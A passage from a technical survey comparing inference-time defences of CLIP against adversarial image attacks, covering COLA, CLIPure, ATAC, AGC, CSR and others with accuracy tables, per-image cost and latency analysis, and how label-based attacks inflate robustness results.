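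Randomness may explain some of CLIPure-Diff's success against Square Attack. The method draws new noise at every step, so the same picture can get different scores on different runs, which makes it harder for the attacker to tell whether a change helped.

The new test also appears to contain an error. FARE, TeCoA and CLIPure-Cos have identical clean accuracy on each of the 13 datasets, averaging 73.5%, although FARE averaged 61.1% and TeCoA 54.2% in the original results. The program probably ran the original CLIP instead of the fine-tuned models, so the test doesn't show that CLIPure-Diff is more robust than fine-tuning.

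### Why a generic text cannot undo an attack

CLIPure-Cos fails for a reason that has little to do with the type of attack. Every step adds a multiple of $b$ and rescales, so the final embedding is a mixture of the original embedding $z$ and the generic text:

$$u = c_1 z + c_2 b, \qquad u \cdot t_k = c_1\, z \cdot t_k + c_2\, b \cdot t_k$$

The generic text doesn't name a class, so its similarity $b \cdot t_k$ should be about the same for every class. Adding it raises all the scores by similar amounts and leaves their order almost unchanged. In the running example, the attacked cat picture has a similarity of 0.96 to "cat" and 1 to "dog". A generic text halfway between the two classes has a similarity of 0.99 to both, so moving the picture's embedding towards it cannot raise the score for "cat" above the score for "dog".

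This also explains why clean accuracy hardly changes even though the steps are large. Suppose the image and the generic text are 75 degrees apart, which is typical for CLIP. The first step turns the embedding by 88 degrees, leaving it 13 degrees beyond the text. The second step brings it back to 69 degrees on the original side, and after ten steps it is at 58 degrees. Zhang and colleagues likewise attribute the clean accuracy to this oscillation. After an odd number of steps, the embedding would be on the far side of the text, where $c_1$ is negative and the classes CLIP considered least likely would tend to score highest.

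Since CLIPure-Cos makes nearly the same predictions as plain CLIP, adversarial images made against plain CLIP should fool it too. The usual test, with an attacker who doesn't know about the defence, would probably have exposed the problem.

### COLA: removing what does not fit the class texts

COLA uses texts that do name the classes. Zhu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing CLIP Robustness via Cross-Modality Alignment*, take 50 descriptions of each class: the usual prompt and 49 more detailed ones from a language model. They collect all the text embeddings in a matrix and use singular value decomposition, a standard method for finding the main directions in a set of vectors, to extract the 256 strongest directions. With these directions as the columns of a matrix $U$, COLA replaces each image embedding by its projection:

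$$\Pi(z) = U U^\top z$$

The projection keeps the part of $z$ in the span of the class text embeddings and removes the rest. The defender computes $U$ once per list of classes, so projection requires only a small matrix multiplication per image.

Projecting the embedding onto the texts' subspace keeps the part of the attack that favours the wrong class, because that part lies inside the subspace. Zhu and colleagues argue that attacks distort the embedding in directions outside the subspace, but their own proof uses the fact that such a distortion does not change the dot product with any text inside it.

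For example, in three dimensions, let "cat" be (0.8, 0.6, 0), "dog" (0.6, 0.8, 0) and an attacked cat picture (0.3, 0.4, 0.866). Projection removes the third coordinate, and rescaling gives (0.6, 0.8, 0), the same vector as "dog".

| | Similarity to "cat" | Similarity to "dog" | Probability of "dog" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before projection | 0.48 | 0.50 | 88% |
| After projection | 0.96 | 1.00 | 98% |

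Both similarities double, so CLIP gives the same wrong answer with more confidence. Zhu and colleagues prove that projection increases the margin of the correct class, but they assume that this class already has the higher similarity. They also show that projection restores the similarity between attacked images and their correct texts. This is weak evidence that projection repairs the embedding, because shortening the embedding before rescaling also raises its similarity to wrong texts.

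Projection can still change the answer when COLA combines several views, because it rescales each view by a different factor. It can also change the order slightly when some texts lie partly outside the 256 directions. In the ablation, projection adds at most about three points of robust accuracy, which fits this analysis.

### Matching views to descriptions

COLA makes five views of the image, including the original, and compares them with the 50 descriptions of each class by optimal transport, which RITA also uses. Optimal transport finds the cheapest way to move goods from suppliers to customers when each supplier has a fixed amount to send and each customer a fixed amount to receive. In COLA the views are the suppliers and the descriptions are the customers. The cost of matching view $n$ to description $m$ of class $y$ is

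$$C_y(n,m) = 1 - \cos\left(\Pi(z_n),\, t_y^m\right)$$

Take two views and two descriptions of each class, and let each view send half of the total and each description receive half.

| Cost | "a photo of a cat" | "a face with whiskers" | "a photo of a dog" | "a long muzzle" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacked original | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Cropped view | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.72 |

For "cat", the lowest-cost plan matches the original image to the plain prompt and the crop to the description of whiskers, for a total cost of 0.5 × 0.70 + 0.5 × 0.64 = 0.67. The lowest-cost plan for "dog" totals 0.5 × 0.69 + 0.5 × 0.72 = 0.705, so COLA predicts "cat". Averaging all four costs for each class would give 0.725 for "cat" and 0.715 for "dog", and the prediction would be "dog". Optimal transport lets a crop of the face be compared mainly with the description of a face. But every description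 has to receive its full share of the weight, so a single good match is not enough for a class to be chosen.

COLA weights the views by their entropy. According to the paper's text, views with lower entropy get more weight, but the printed formula gives more weight to views with higher entropy. The algorithm in the appendix has the same sign as the formula, and readers cannot tell from the results which version the experiments used.

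### COLA's results and speed

With ViT-B/32 and ten-step PGD at 1/255, COLA averages 46.2% robust accuracy over nine datasets. On ImageNet it reaches 50.0%, compared with 40.0% for TTC. Zhu and colleagues also tested the nine datasets with PGD at 4/255 and with the Carlini–Wagner (CW) attack at 1/255, which lowers the correct class's score relative to its strongest rival. Averaging their individual results gives:

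| Defence | Clean (%) | Robust, CW at 1/255 (%) | Robust, PGD at 4/255 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended CLIP | 59.6 | 3.6 | 0.1 |
| TTE | 60.1 | 31.7 | 6.4 |
| TTC | 58.6 (54.1 in the 4/255 test) | 37.4 | 16.7 |
| COLA | 62.0 | 41.0 | 24.6 |

COLA has the highest accuracy in every column, but its lead is smaller than Zhu and colleagues claim. They describe gains over TTC of more than 50 points on Food101, SUN397 and Caltech101 at 4/255, but their table shows 6 to 11 points. ATAC and AGC report over 80% with the same encoder and budget, though on different sets of datasets. COLA never moves the embedding past the views, so it probably benefits less from the true label than ATAC and AGC do.

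About half of COLA's gain in clean accuracy comes from EuroSAT, where accuracy rises from 42.6% to 53.8%. Several view-based defences lose accuracy on this dataset. The detailed descriptions may explain some of the gain, since a language model can describe what a river or motorway looks like from above. The ablation does not separate the effects of the descriptions, the views and the transport step.

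COLA is much less robust on larger encoders, averaging 20.7% over the nine datasets with ViT-B/16 and 24.6% with ViT-L/14. TTC also does worse on these encoders than on ViT-B/32, which suggests that something in the test changed besides the encoder. Under AutoAttack, COLA scores 18.9% on the nine datasets, and its clean accuracy matches the ViT-B/16 results.

Accounts differ on how fast COLA is. *Contrastive Spectral Rectification* cites it as an example of high latency, while Fu and Zhang call it more efficient than the other defences in their comparison. In Zhu and colleagues' own test, classifying ImageNet took 10 minutes with plain CLIP, 28 with COLA and 40 with TTC. If they used the usual set of 50,000 images, plain CLIP took 12 milliseconds per image, which is slow for ViT-B/32 on an RTX 3090. Loading the images probably took much of that time, so COLA's total time, 2.8 times that of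 plain CLIP, may understate its extra computation.

COLA needs five forward passes per image and no backward pass, but it also solves one transport problem per class. On ImageNet, that means solving 1,000 problems and computing 250,000 similarities between views and descriptions for each image. Like R-TPT, it therefore slows down as the number of classes grows, although it never reruns the text encoder.

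### When the correct class is missing

Both papers test on datasets where the correct class is always among the texts supplied. If it is missing, no defence can produce the right label, because CLIP can only choose from the list. At best, the system could detect that none of the supplied classes fits.

COLA's projection makes this harder. Suppose a clean picture of a fox has the embedding (0.3, 0.4, 0.866), and the text for "fox" is (0.2, 0.2, 0.96). If "fox" is on the list, it has by far the highest similarity, at 0.97. If the list contains only "cat" and "dog", the projection removes the third coordinate, which identifies the fox. The similarity to "dog" then rises from 0.50 to 1.00, and a system that rejects images with low similarity would accept this one. The effect should be weaker in practice, because COLA keeps 256 of the 512 directions in ViT-B/32. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge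 that the subspace may reflect a particular dataset and generalise poorly to unfamiliar images or wording.

CLIPure's correction doesn't depend on the class list, because its generic text contains no class names. ATAC's and AGC's corrections don't depend on the list either. A user of these three defences can add "fox" to the list later and compare the stored embedding with the new text. With COLA, the user would have to recompute the subspace and project the original embedding again.

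## What each defence costs per image

Whether a defence uses gradients is a poor predictor of the resources it needs. CLIPure-Cos takes ten gradient steps but adds only 14% to CLIP's running time, while AGC takes no gradient steps but encodes 33 versions of every image. The defences also rank differently depending on whether we measure computation, latency or memory use.

### Counting passes

The table gives the number of passes through the image encoder unless an entry specifies the text encoder. Because every defence here keeps CLIP's weights fixed, a backward pass counts as one forward pass. The last column gives the activations the program must hold in memory at once.

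| Defence | Forward passes | Backward passes | Total | Reuses stored text embeddings? | Activations in memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended CLIP | 1 | 0 | 1 | Yes | One layer, 1 image |
| Low-pass filtering | 1 | 0 | 1 | Yes | One layer, 1 image |
| CLIPure-Cos | 1 | 0 | 1 | Yes | One layer, 1 image |
| COLA | 5 | 0 | 5 | Yes, 50 per class | One layer, 5 images |
| ATAC | 6 | 0 | 6 | Yes | One layer, 6 images |
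| TTE | 9 | 0 | 9 | Yes | One layer, 9 images |
| AOM, ten copies | 11 | 0 | 11 | Yes | One layer, 11 images |
| DefendCLIP, ten copies | 13 | 0 | 13 | Yes | One layer, up to 13 images |
| ReACT-CLIP | 14 | 0 | 14 | Yes | One layer, 10 images |
| AGC | 33 | 0 | 33 | Yes | One layer, 33 images |
| MTA, T-VSS | 64 | 0 | 64 | Yes | One layer, 64 images |
| TTC, two steps | 5 | 2 | 7 | Yes | All layers, 1 image |
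| TTC, five steps | 8 | 5 | 13 | Yes | All layers, 1 image |
| CSR, image passes the gate | 2 | 0 | 2 | Yes | One layer, 2 images |
| CSR, image flagged | 6 | 3 | 9 | Yes | All layers, 1 image |
| TTP, image passes the gate | 2 | 0 | 2 | Yes | One layer, 2 images |
| TTP, image flagged | 79 | 6 | 85 | Yes | All layers, 6 views |
| R-TPT, 37 classes | 64 image, 74 text | 37 text | About 83 | No | All text layers, 37 prompts |
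| R-TPT, 1,000 classes | 64 image, 2,000 text | 1,000 text | About 560 | No | All text layers, 1,000 prompts |

The row for flagged images in TTP is based on keeping six of the 64 views, about a tenth, as TAPT does. For R-TPT, six text passes count as one image pass, which is roughly the ratio of their computation with ViT-B/16. An image pass takes only about a quarter as much computation with ViT-B/32, so each text pass would count for about four times as much relative to an image pass.

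ATAC's six passes are close to TTC's seven, but AGC needs almost four times as many passes as CSR does on an attacked image.

More efficient code could lower some of these counts. CSR's first gradient step starts from the received image, which the gate has already encoded. The pseudocode in *Contrastive Spectral Rectification* also uses a third gradient to update the pixels but never scores the result, so that update cannot affect the answer. Code that reused the gate's encoding, skipped the third backward pass and kept the best version's embedding would need six passes instead of nine.

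Malik and colleagues count 14 passes for ReACT-CLIP: one for the received image, two for the drifts, one for the mildly altered copy and ten for the anchor. Their algorithm builds the anchor before applying the gate, so even a clean image takes all 14. Running the gate first would reduce this to four passes for an image left unchanged. The gate flags 4.6% of the clean images that CLIP classifies correctly, so with this order, correctly classified clean images would average about 4.5 passes (4 + 0.046 × 10).

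With this arrangement, the altered copy would also save enough computation to offset what it adds. Without the copy, the gate would take three passes but flag 25.8% of these clean images, and the average would be 5.6 passes per image. ATAC cannot save computation this way, because its gate needs the embeddings of all five views and the correction that follows takes almost no computation.

### Memory and what a program can store

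Text embeddings take up little space. For ImageNet's 1,000 classes, the 512-number embeddings of the ViT-B models take up about 1 megabyte at two bytes per number. The embeddings of COLA's 50 descriptions per class take up about 51 megabytes.

R-TPT's text activations take far more memory. Kim and Um's measurements on Caltech101 imply about 14 megabytes per class, so ImageNet's 1,000 classes would need about 14 gigabytes per image. Each image gets its own prompt, so tuning ten images together would take about 140 gigabytes, more than the 80 gigabytes on the largest A100 graphics card. A program can recompute activations instead of storing them, but this adds roughly another forward pass.

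Defences without a backward pass need far less memory, even with many views. ViT-B/16 represents an image as 197 vectors of 768 numbers each. At two bytes per number, one layer's output for AGC's 33 images therefore takes about 10 megabytes, and the widest step inside a layer takes about 40.

A service that uses the same picture many times, such as a photo search engine, can also store the corrected image embeddings from CSR, ATAC and AGC. R-TPT tunes its prompt for one picture and one list of classes, so it would have to run again whenever the list changed.

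### The published timings

Three papers each timed several defences on one type of graphics card. *ATAC* used an RTX A6000 and averaged over six datasets, *Contrastive Spectral Rectification* used an RTX 4090, and Li and colleagues used an A100.

| Card | Defence | Milliseconds per image | Relative to plain CLIP | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX A6000 | Undefended CLIP | 3.6 | 1 | 1 |
| RTX A6000 | ATAC | 18.4 | 5.1 | 6 |
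| RTX A6000 | TTC, five steps | 20.7 | 5.7 | 13 |
| RTX A6000 | R-TPT | 916 | 252 | Over 64 |
| RTX 4090 | Undefended CLIP | 3.4 | 1 | 1 |
| RTX 4090 | CSR, clean images | 4.2 | 1.2 | 2 |
| RTX 4090 | TTE | 5.4 | 1.6 | 9 |
| RTX 4090 | CSR, attacked images | 26.2 | 7.8 | 9 |
| RTX 4090 | TTC, attacked images | 35.1 | 10.4 | 7 or 13 |
| RTX 4090 | R-TPT | 176 | 52 | Over 64 |
| A100 | Undefended CLIP | 5.7 | 1 | 1 |
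| A100 | TTP, clean images | 6.0 | 1.1 | 2 |
| A100 | AGC | 9.1 | 1.6 | 33 |
| A100 | TTP, attacked images | 97 | 17 | About 85 |
| A100 | R-TPT | 270 | 47 | Over 64 |

On an RTX 4090, classifying a million images one at a time would take 56 minutes with plain CLIP, an hour and a half with TTE, almost 10 hours with TTC and 49 hours with R-TPT.

The papers' headline speed comparisons depend on what share of the images are attacked. Li and colleagues' claim that AGC is ten times faster than the best earlier defence holds only for attacked images, since TTP is a third faster than AGC on clean ones. CSR's paper reports that R-TPT takes about 12 times as long as CSR, but this is an average for a mix in which half the images are attacked. R-TPT takes 42 times as long as CSR on clean images and 7 times as long on attacked ones. *ATAC* describes its overhead as minimal, although its own test shows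 a fivefold slowdown.

A slow defence can still be weak. The test on the RTX 4090 also included two older gradient-based defences, HD and Anti-Adv. HD takes about 189 milliseconds on an attacked image and averages 11.0% robust accuracy with ViT-B/16 at 1/255. Anti-Adv takes 32 milliseconds and reaches 34.4%, about the same accuracy as a low-pass filter followed by one forward pass.

### Why R-TPT's slowdown ranges from 47 to 252

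Plain CLIP takes between 3.4 and 5.7 milliseconds in all three tests, so the difference comes mainly from R-TPT's running time. The encoder doesn't explain it, because *ATAC* reports the longest time with ViT-B/32, which needs less computation than ViT-B/16. The graphics card doesn't explain it either, because R-TPT ran five times faster on the RTX 4090 than on the RTX A6000, while the 4090's peak speed is only about twice as high. Results from two papers that used an A100 differ even more. Li and colleagues measured 0.27 seconds per image, and Kim and Um measured 1.67 seconds with ResNet-50.

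The most likely cause of the gap between R-TPT's times on the RTX A6000 and the RTX 4090 is work done outside the encoders. R-TPT makes 63 AugMix views of each image, and programs often do this on the CPU instead of the GPU. In Sheng and colleagues' timings, each view beyond the first 16 added about 8 milliseconds, while each extra view in AGC adds only about 0.1 milliseconds. Differences between encoders and GPUs are unlikely to account for a factor of 80, so most of those 8 milliseconds probably went into making the view. At that rate, 63 views would take about half a second, which is about two thirds of the gap.

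The spread of R-TPT's times in *ATAC* also suggests that prompt tuning doesn't take most of the time. The standard deviation is 12% of the mean. If prompt tuning took most of the time, the times would probably vary more between datasets, because the paper's datasets have between 10 and 257 classes. However, the spread would be weak evidence if the six datasets timed had similar numbers of classes.

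A program that generated the views faster could therefore remove much of R-TPT's delay without changing the method, though the text passes would remain. Neither *ATAC* nor Li and colleagues tested a dataset with more than 257 classes, so R-TPT probably takes longer per image on ImageNet than they reported.

### Why ATAC is barely faster than TTC

With five gradient steps, TTC needs the equivalent of 13 passes and ATAC needs six, yet ATAC is only 2.3 milliseconds faster. A rough calculation suggests where the rest of ATAC's time goes. If each image has a fixed overhead, such as loading, and every pass takes the same time, CLIP's 3.63 milliseconds and TTC's 20.67 imply 1.42 milliseconds per pass and 2.21 of overhead.

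On these assumptions, ATAC should take 10.7 milliseconds, but it takes 18.4. Flipping and rotating the image may account for the other 7.7 milliseconds, about 1.5 for each of the five copies. TTC needs only random noise, which a graphics card generates very quickly.

Differences in batch size could also explain the result, but *ATAC* does not report batch sizes. If TTC ran on many images together but ATAC ran on one at a time, TTC would look faster than it is for a single image. CLIP's own timing also varies a lot, with a mean of 3.63 milliseconds and a standard deviation of 1.67. The encoder does the same work on every dataset, so the variation must come from something else, such as loading files of different sizes.

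### Latency on an idle card, throughput on a busy one

For each input image, AGC encodes 32 more images than plain CLIP but takes 1.6 times as long, 9.1 milliseconds instead of 5.7. If each of the 33 encodings took 5.7 milliseconds, AGC would take 188 milliseconds.

The extra views add almost no time because one image leaves most of the GPU idle. A pass through ViT-B/32 takes about 9 billion arithmetic operations, and an A100 can perform up to 312 trillion per second at half precision, so one pass at full speed would take about 0.03 milliseconds. Plain CLIP takes far longer, mainly because the encoder runs as a long series of steps and the computer has to start each one on the GPU in turn. This overhead is fixed, since a batch of 33 images goes through the same steps with more data in each.

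AGC's reported time is also too short to include making 32 warps at the 1.5 milliseconds per copy estimated for ATAC, which would take 48 milliseconds. Li and colleagues must have made the warps much faster, perhaps on the graphics card, or left this work out of the measurement. A defender who makes them on the main processor could see a much longer delay.

Gradient steps run one after another, so they cannot share overhead as batched passes do. On an attacked image, TTE and CSR each need the equivalent of nine passes. TTE runs its nine in one batch and takes 5.4 milliseconds, while CSR takes 26.2 on the same card. ReACT-CLIP has to measure the drifts before it can choose the noise for the anchor, so it runs its 14 passes in two batches, one after the other. Malik and colleagues give no timings, but ReACT-CLIP should take roughly twice as long as plain CLIP on an idle card.

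Someone who classifies a single photograph cares about latency, the delay per image, but a service that handles a constant stream of images cares more about throughput, the number it can process per second. Such a service can fill the card with images from many users, which leaves no idle capacity for a defence's extra views. A defence that makes n passes per image then cuts throughput to about 1/n of what it would be with a single pass.

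Suppose a fully loaded card can process 3,300 images per second with plain CLIP. The table of passes gives these approximate rates for the defended model:

| Defence | Images per second on a busy card | Time relative to plain CLIP on an idle card |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended CLIP | 3,300 | 1 |
| CSR, clean images | 1,650 | 1.2 |
| ATAC | 550 | 5.1 |
| TTC, two steps | 470 | 10.4 or less |
| TTE | 370 | 1.6 |
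| CSR, attacked images | 370 | 7.8 |
| AGC | 100 | 1.6 |

AGC has one of the lowest latencies on an idle card but the lowest throughput in this table. Running it on every image would take about 33 times as many cards as plain CLIP, and nearly five times as many as TTC with two steps. AGC therefore beats TTC only on latency. It beats R-TPT on both latency and computation, because R-TPT needs at least 64 image passes in addition to its text passes.

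In A-TPT, however, each extra view adds time because the method backpropagates through the image encoder for every view. Hai and colleagues found that going from 64 views to 32 cut the time per image by 60%, and going from 32 to 16 cut it by half.

A service could reduce AGC's computation by using fewer views, which Li and colleagues found has little effect on accuracy. With 16 warps, AGC would need 17 passes and about half the computation, although its latency would hardly change. Using three noisy copies instead of ten would reduce ReACT-CLIP to seven passes.

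Another option is to put the gate from CSR or TTP in front of AGC. The gate takes two passes, and AGC would need 32 more for each flagged image. If the gate flagged 2% of images, the average would be 2 + 0.02 × 32 ≈ 2.6 passes. Attacked images that the gate missed would receive no correction.

### When a gate saves time

Let $C_0$ be the cost of an image that passes the gate, $C_1$ the cost of a flagged image, and $C$ the cost of another defence that treats every image the same. If the gate flags a share $s$ of all images, the two defences have the same average cost when

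$$s = \frac{C - C_0}{C_1 - C_0}$$

CSR and TTE take the same average time per image on the RTX 4090 when (5.42 − 4.16) / (26.18 − 4.16), or about 5.7%, of images are attacked. CSR is faster below that share. For TTP and AGC on the A100, the break-even share is (9.1 − 6.0) / (97 − 6.0), or about 3.4%.

False alarms count towards these shares, because a flagged image takes the same time to process whether or not it was attacked. On clean images, TTP takes 0.3 milliseconds longer than plain CLIP, so its gate flagged at most about one in 300 clean images in that test. The gate's measured accuracy on ViT-B/32 is consistent with a false-alarm rate of up to 2.6%. If TTP flagged 2% of clean images, their average time would rise from 6.0 to 7.8 milliseconds, and the break-even point would fall to 1.4% attacked images. At a false-alarm rate of 3.4%, TTP would lose its speed advantage even if no images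 were attacked.

Gates save far more computation than waiting time, so the comparison favours them much more on a busy card. CSR takes two passes for an unflagged image and nine for a flagged one, so it never needs more computation than TTE. TTP takes two passes for an unflagged image and about 85 for a flagged one, compared with AGC's 33 for every image. The share of flagged images at which TTP and AGC break even therefore rises from 3.4% to (33 − 2) / (85 − 2), or 37%.

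TTP needs less compute than AGC below its break-even point, but AGC's robust accuracy on ViT-B/16 is about twice as high in Li and colleagues' tests.

### How an attacker can raise the bill

The time and computation a gated defence needs depend on the images people send. If every image fails TTP's gate, the time per image rises from 6 milliseconds to 97, and the computation from two passes to about 85. If every image fails CSR's gate, the time rises about sixfold and the computation from two passes to nine. An attacker who sends a tenth of the images can raise TTP's average time to 15 milliseconds and its average computation to about 10 passes.

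Such an attacker only needs an image that fails the gate, whether or not the final answer is wrong. An ordinary PGD image computed on the public version of CLIP usually will fail, and the change to the image can be visible. The attacker can compute the image once and send it repeatedly. A service can store its answers and recognise an identical file, but the attacker can avoid a match by changing a single pixel.

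ATAC and AGC avoid this problem because they do the same amount of work for every image. A service with a gated defence needs either spare capacity or a limit on how many flagged images it processes per second. It can refuse images above that limit, but this also turns away some honest users whose images were flagged by mistake. If it instead classifies the excess images without correction, an attacker can use up the limit with other flagged images and then send the one they want misclassified.

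## What survives when the attack changes

AGC's largest gap between attacked and clean images is on EuroSAT with ViT-B/32, where it scores 93.4% on attacked images and 30.0% on clean ones. Undefended CLIP classifies 35.8% of the clean images correctly. Even if AGC labels all of those correctly after the attack, its other 57.6 points must come from the 64.2% that CLIP misclassified, so it correctly labels about nine in ten of them once they are attacked. Across the eight datasets that Li and colleagues used, such images account for at least 24 to 30 points of AGC's robust accuracy, depending on the encoder.

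### How an attack reveals the label

*ATAC* attributes results like these to the true label, which a defence can recover by reversing the attack's push.

The gradient of the loss with respect to the embedding $z$ shows where the label enters:

$$\nabla_z L = \frac{1}{\tau}\left(\sum_k p_k t_k - t_y\right)$$

This direction moves $z$ towards the texts of the classes CLIP currently favours and away from $t_y$, the text of the true class, so the opposite direction moves it towards $t_y$. The attacker can change only pixels, so $z$ follows the first direction only roughly.

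In a targeted attack, the attacker picks a wrong class $w$ and raises its probability. The embedding then moves roughly along

$$\frac{1}{\tau}\left(t_w - \sum_k p_k t_k\right)$$

This formula does not include the true label. Reversing the movement takes the embedding away from $w$ and back towards the classes CLIP favoured before, whether they were right or wrong.

In a two-dimensional example, the text embedding for "cat", (0.8, 0.6), lies at about 37 degrees, and the one for "dog", (0.6, 0.8), at about 53 degrees. CLIP classifies an image as "cat" if its embedding lies below 45 degrees and as "dog" if it lies above. A blurry picture has a clean embedding at 50 degrees, so CLIP classifies it as "dog". In this example, every attack moves the embedding by 20 degrees, the average transformed view keeps 60% of this displacement, and the defence moves the embedding by 3.5 times the distance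 from the attacked embedding to the average view.

| Attack | Attacked embedding | Average view | Corrected embedding | Final answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Away from "cat" | 70° | 62° | 42° | "cat" |
| Away from "dog" | 30° | 38° | 58° | "dog" |
| No label, happens to move up | 70° | 62° | 42° | "cat" |

The standard attack moves the embedding away from the correct label, so it moves it one way if the picture shows a cat and the opposite way if it shows a dog. The defence gives the correct answer in both cases, although the picture and its clean embedding are the same. If an attacker ignores the label and moves the embedding in whichever direction the encoder is most sensitive to, the final answer has nothing to do with what the picture shows. A step of exactly 2.5 times the distance would return the embedding to 50 degrees in all three cases, and CLIP would give its original answer.

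### Attacks with less information about the label

*ATAC* tests this explanation by changing how much the attack depends on the true label. The table gives averages over six datasets with ViT-B/32, at a budget of 4/255 unless stated otherwise.

| Attack | Undefended CLIP (%) | ATAC (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard PGD | 0.0 | 81.4 |
| Standard PGD at 127.5/255 | 0.0 | 88.7 |
| PGD that stops at the first error | 0.0 | 54.1 |
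| PGD that uses no label | 10.0 | 37.5 |
| PGD aimed at a chosen wrong class | 0.2 | 35.4 |

The attack that uses no label pushes the image's embedding as far as possible from its original position. It leaves undefended CLIP with 10.0% accuracy, so it is weaker than the standard attack on that model, but it is much more effective against ATAC.

Undefended CLIP correctly classifies 60.8% of the clean images in these datasets, so the other 21 points of ATAC's score under standard PGD must come from the attack. The label may also account for some of the further fall to 35–38%, but there may be other causes. For example, an attack that stops early moves the embedding less, so ATAC's gate may miss it.

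The losses differ widely between datasets. Against the targeted attack, ATAC still reaches 88.2% accuracy on STL-10, which has ten easily distinguished classes. Its accuracy falls from 85.7% to 24.7% on Flowers102 and from 86.3% to 18.0% on CIFAR-100. A correction probably has to be much more precise when there are about a hundred similar classes.

When the attack stops at the first error, ATAC scores 49.7% on DTD, above the 40.6% that undefended CLIP scores on the clean images. This contradicts the paper's claim that robust accuracy no longer exceeds clean accuracy in any of the tests that limit how much the attack reveals about the label. The attack probably takes at least one step on every image, including those that CLIP already misclassifies, and one step is enough to reveal something about the label.

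These figures can be far above the accuracy under a worst-case attack, as the result at 127.5/255 shows. With that budget, an attacker can turn every picture into the same grey square, and no defence could then do better than guessing. ATAC still scores 88.7% because PGD optimises the image to mislead undefended CLIP, not to defeat the defence.

ATAC's lead over other defences also depends on how the attack uses the label. Against standard PGD, R-TPT averages 32.6% on the same six datasets, 49 points below ATAC. ATAC's scores against the targeted and label-free attacks are only 3 to 5 points above that 32.6%. The paper did not test R-TPT against those two attacks, so it is unclear which defence would do better against them.

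CSR's accuracy against PGD also falls when the attack doesn't use the true label. *Contrastive Spectral Rectification* repeats that comparison with APGD, a stronger version of PGD that adjusts its step size as it runs. The tests use ImageNet, ViT-B/16 and a perturbation budget of 4/255.

| Aim of the attack | TTC (%) | FARE (%) | CSR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Away from the correct text | 0.3 | 45.9 | 60.1 |
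| Towards a chosen wrong class | 6.2 | 46.3 | 45.0 |
| Away from the original embedding, no label | 1.6 | 46.0 | 47.6 |

CSR leads the fine-tuned model FARE by 14 points when the attack uses the true label, but the two score about the same when it doesn't. FARE scores almost the same in all three tests because it does not try to reverse the attack. It loses only about two points from its clean accuracy of 48.0%, which suggests that the attacker computed the adversarial images on the original CLIP rather than FARE. FARE would probably do worse against an attack on its own weights.

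When ordinary PGD changes from avoiding the correct text to aiming at a wrong class, TTC's accuracy rises from 2.7% to 25.4%, while CSR's falls. This fits the idea that CSR benefits more than TTC from the direction of a label-based attack.

CSR can still repair much of the damage without help from a label. In a segmentation test, which requires outlining the objects in a picture, a label-free attack lowered an undefended CLIP system's score from 37.7 to 20.8. With CSR, the system scored 37.5 both under attack and on clean pictures. CSR also helped LLaVA, a chatbot that uses CLIP's image encoder, against attacks on particular objects in a picture. LLaVA's accuracy in describing attacked pictures was 21.3% of its unattacked level without CSR and 64.3% with it.

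### AutoAttack

Researchers often use AutoAttack, a standard suite of attacks, to check results obtained with PGD. *Contrastive Spectral Rectification* runs only AutoAttack's APGD component, for 50 steps at 4/255 on ViT-B/16. The table compares APGD with 50-step PGD on six general datasets, including ImageNet and CIFAR-10, and on all 16 datasets. The 16-dataset averages weight each group of datasets by its size.

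| Defence | General, PGD (%) | General, APGD (%) | All 16, PGD (%) | All 16, APGD (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TTC | 14.7 | 0.6 | 8.5 | 0.3 |
| TTE | 13.4 | 11.5 | 9.0 | 7.5 |
| Low-pass filtering | 37.4 | 30.8 | 22.5 | 18.6 |
| R-TPT | 36.2 | 28.4 | 35.4 | 30.5 |
| FARE | 65.8 | 65.4 | 48.6 | 48.3 |
| CSR | 78.0 | 66.4 | 64.4 | 52.4 |

TTC loses nearly all of its remaining robustness. CSR loses 12 points but still scores well above the other inference-time defences. CSR's average accuracy over all 16 datasets is 52.4%; the 66.4% that the paper calls its average covers only the general datasets. The TTE results may contain an error, because the paper lists the same two figures for both the general and the specialised datasets.

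*ATAC* tests with a fuller version of AutoAttack that has six attacks, including targeted ones and one that needs no gradients. At 4/255, ATAC averages 60.2% against it on the six datasets from the label tests, 21 points lower than against standard PGD. The individual results suggest that something other than a stronger attack explains the drop.

| Dataset | Undefended CLIP, clean (%) | ATAC, AutoAttack (%) |
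|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 85.1 | 85.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | 57.2 | 57.5 |
| STL-10 | 96.4 | 96.4 |
| Flowers102 | 65.6 | 64.8 |
| Aircraft | 20.2 | 17.5 |
| DTD | 40.1 | 40.0 |

ATAC's accuracy under attack is almost the same as CLIP's clean accuracy on every dataset except Aircraft. Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, point out that AutoAttack by default returns the original image if the model already misclassifies it. If the test used this default, the images CLIP gets wrong had no perturbation to give ATAC information about the label. In that case, ATAC repaired nearly all the others, and the 21-point fall mostly reflects the lack of that information.

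The targeted attacks in the suite would have had little effect, because the standard program runs each attack only on images that the earlier ones failed to break, and undefended CLIP fails on almost every image straight away.

Croce and colleagues also warn that AutoAttack can be a weak choice when the attacker computes images on one model and uses them against another. Once AutoAttack finds an error, it does not increase the model's confidence in the wrong answer, so the error can disappear when a defence processes the image. One older defence had 67.0% accuracy on AutoAttack images and 63.9% on APGD images chosen for the highest loss.

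This may help explain why published results for TTC disagree. At the same budget, Malik and colleagues measured 23.6% for TTC under AutoAttack on nine datasets, compared with 0.3% in the CSR test. The two tests also used different encoders and datasets. In the same tests, Malik and colleagues measured 37.1% for SS-TPT, 48.9% for DefendCLIP, 52.5% for AOM and 60.8% for ReACT-CLIP. ReACT-CLIP stayed between 57.9% and 60.8% at budgets from 1/255 to 16/255.

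AOM did better against 100-step PGD, with 61.1% on the same nine datasets. After CLIP first misclassifies an image, a long PGD run keeps pushing the embedding away from the true class, which probably makes the direction of the push easier to estimate. In tests of this kind, more attack steps don't necessarily make the attack harder to defend against.

### Patches and changes of colour

All the attacks so far change every pixel slightly, mostly in fine detail that CSR's filter can remove. *Contrastive Spectral Rectification* also tests two other kinds of attack on ImageNet.

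| Attack | Undefended CLIP (%) | TTC (%) | CSR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small patch in one corner | 0.0 | 30.0 | 57.3 |
| Colour change across the whole picture | 2.2 | 6.4 | 3.7 |

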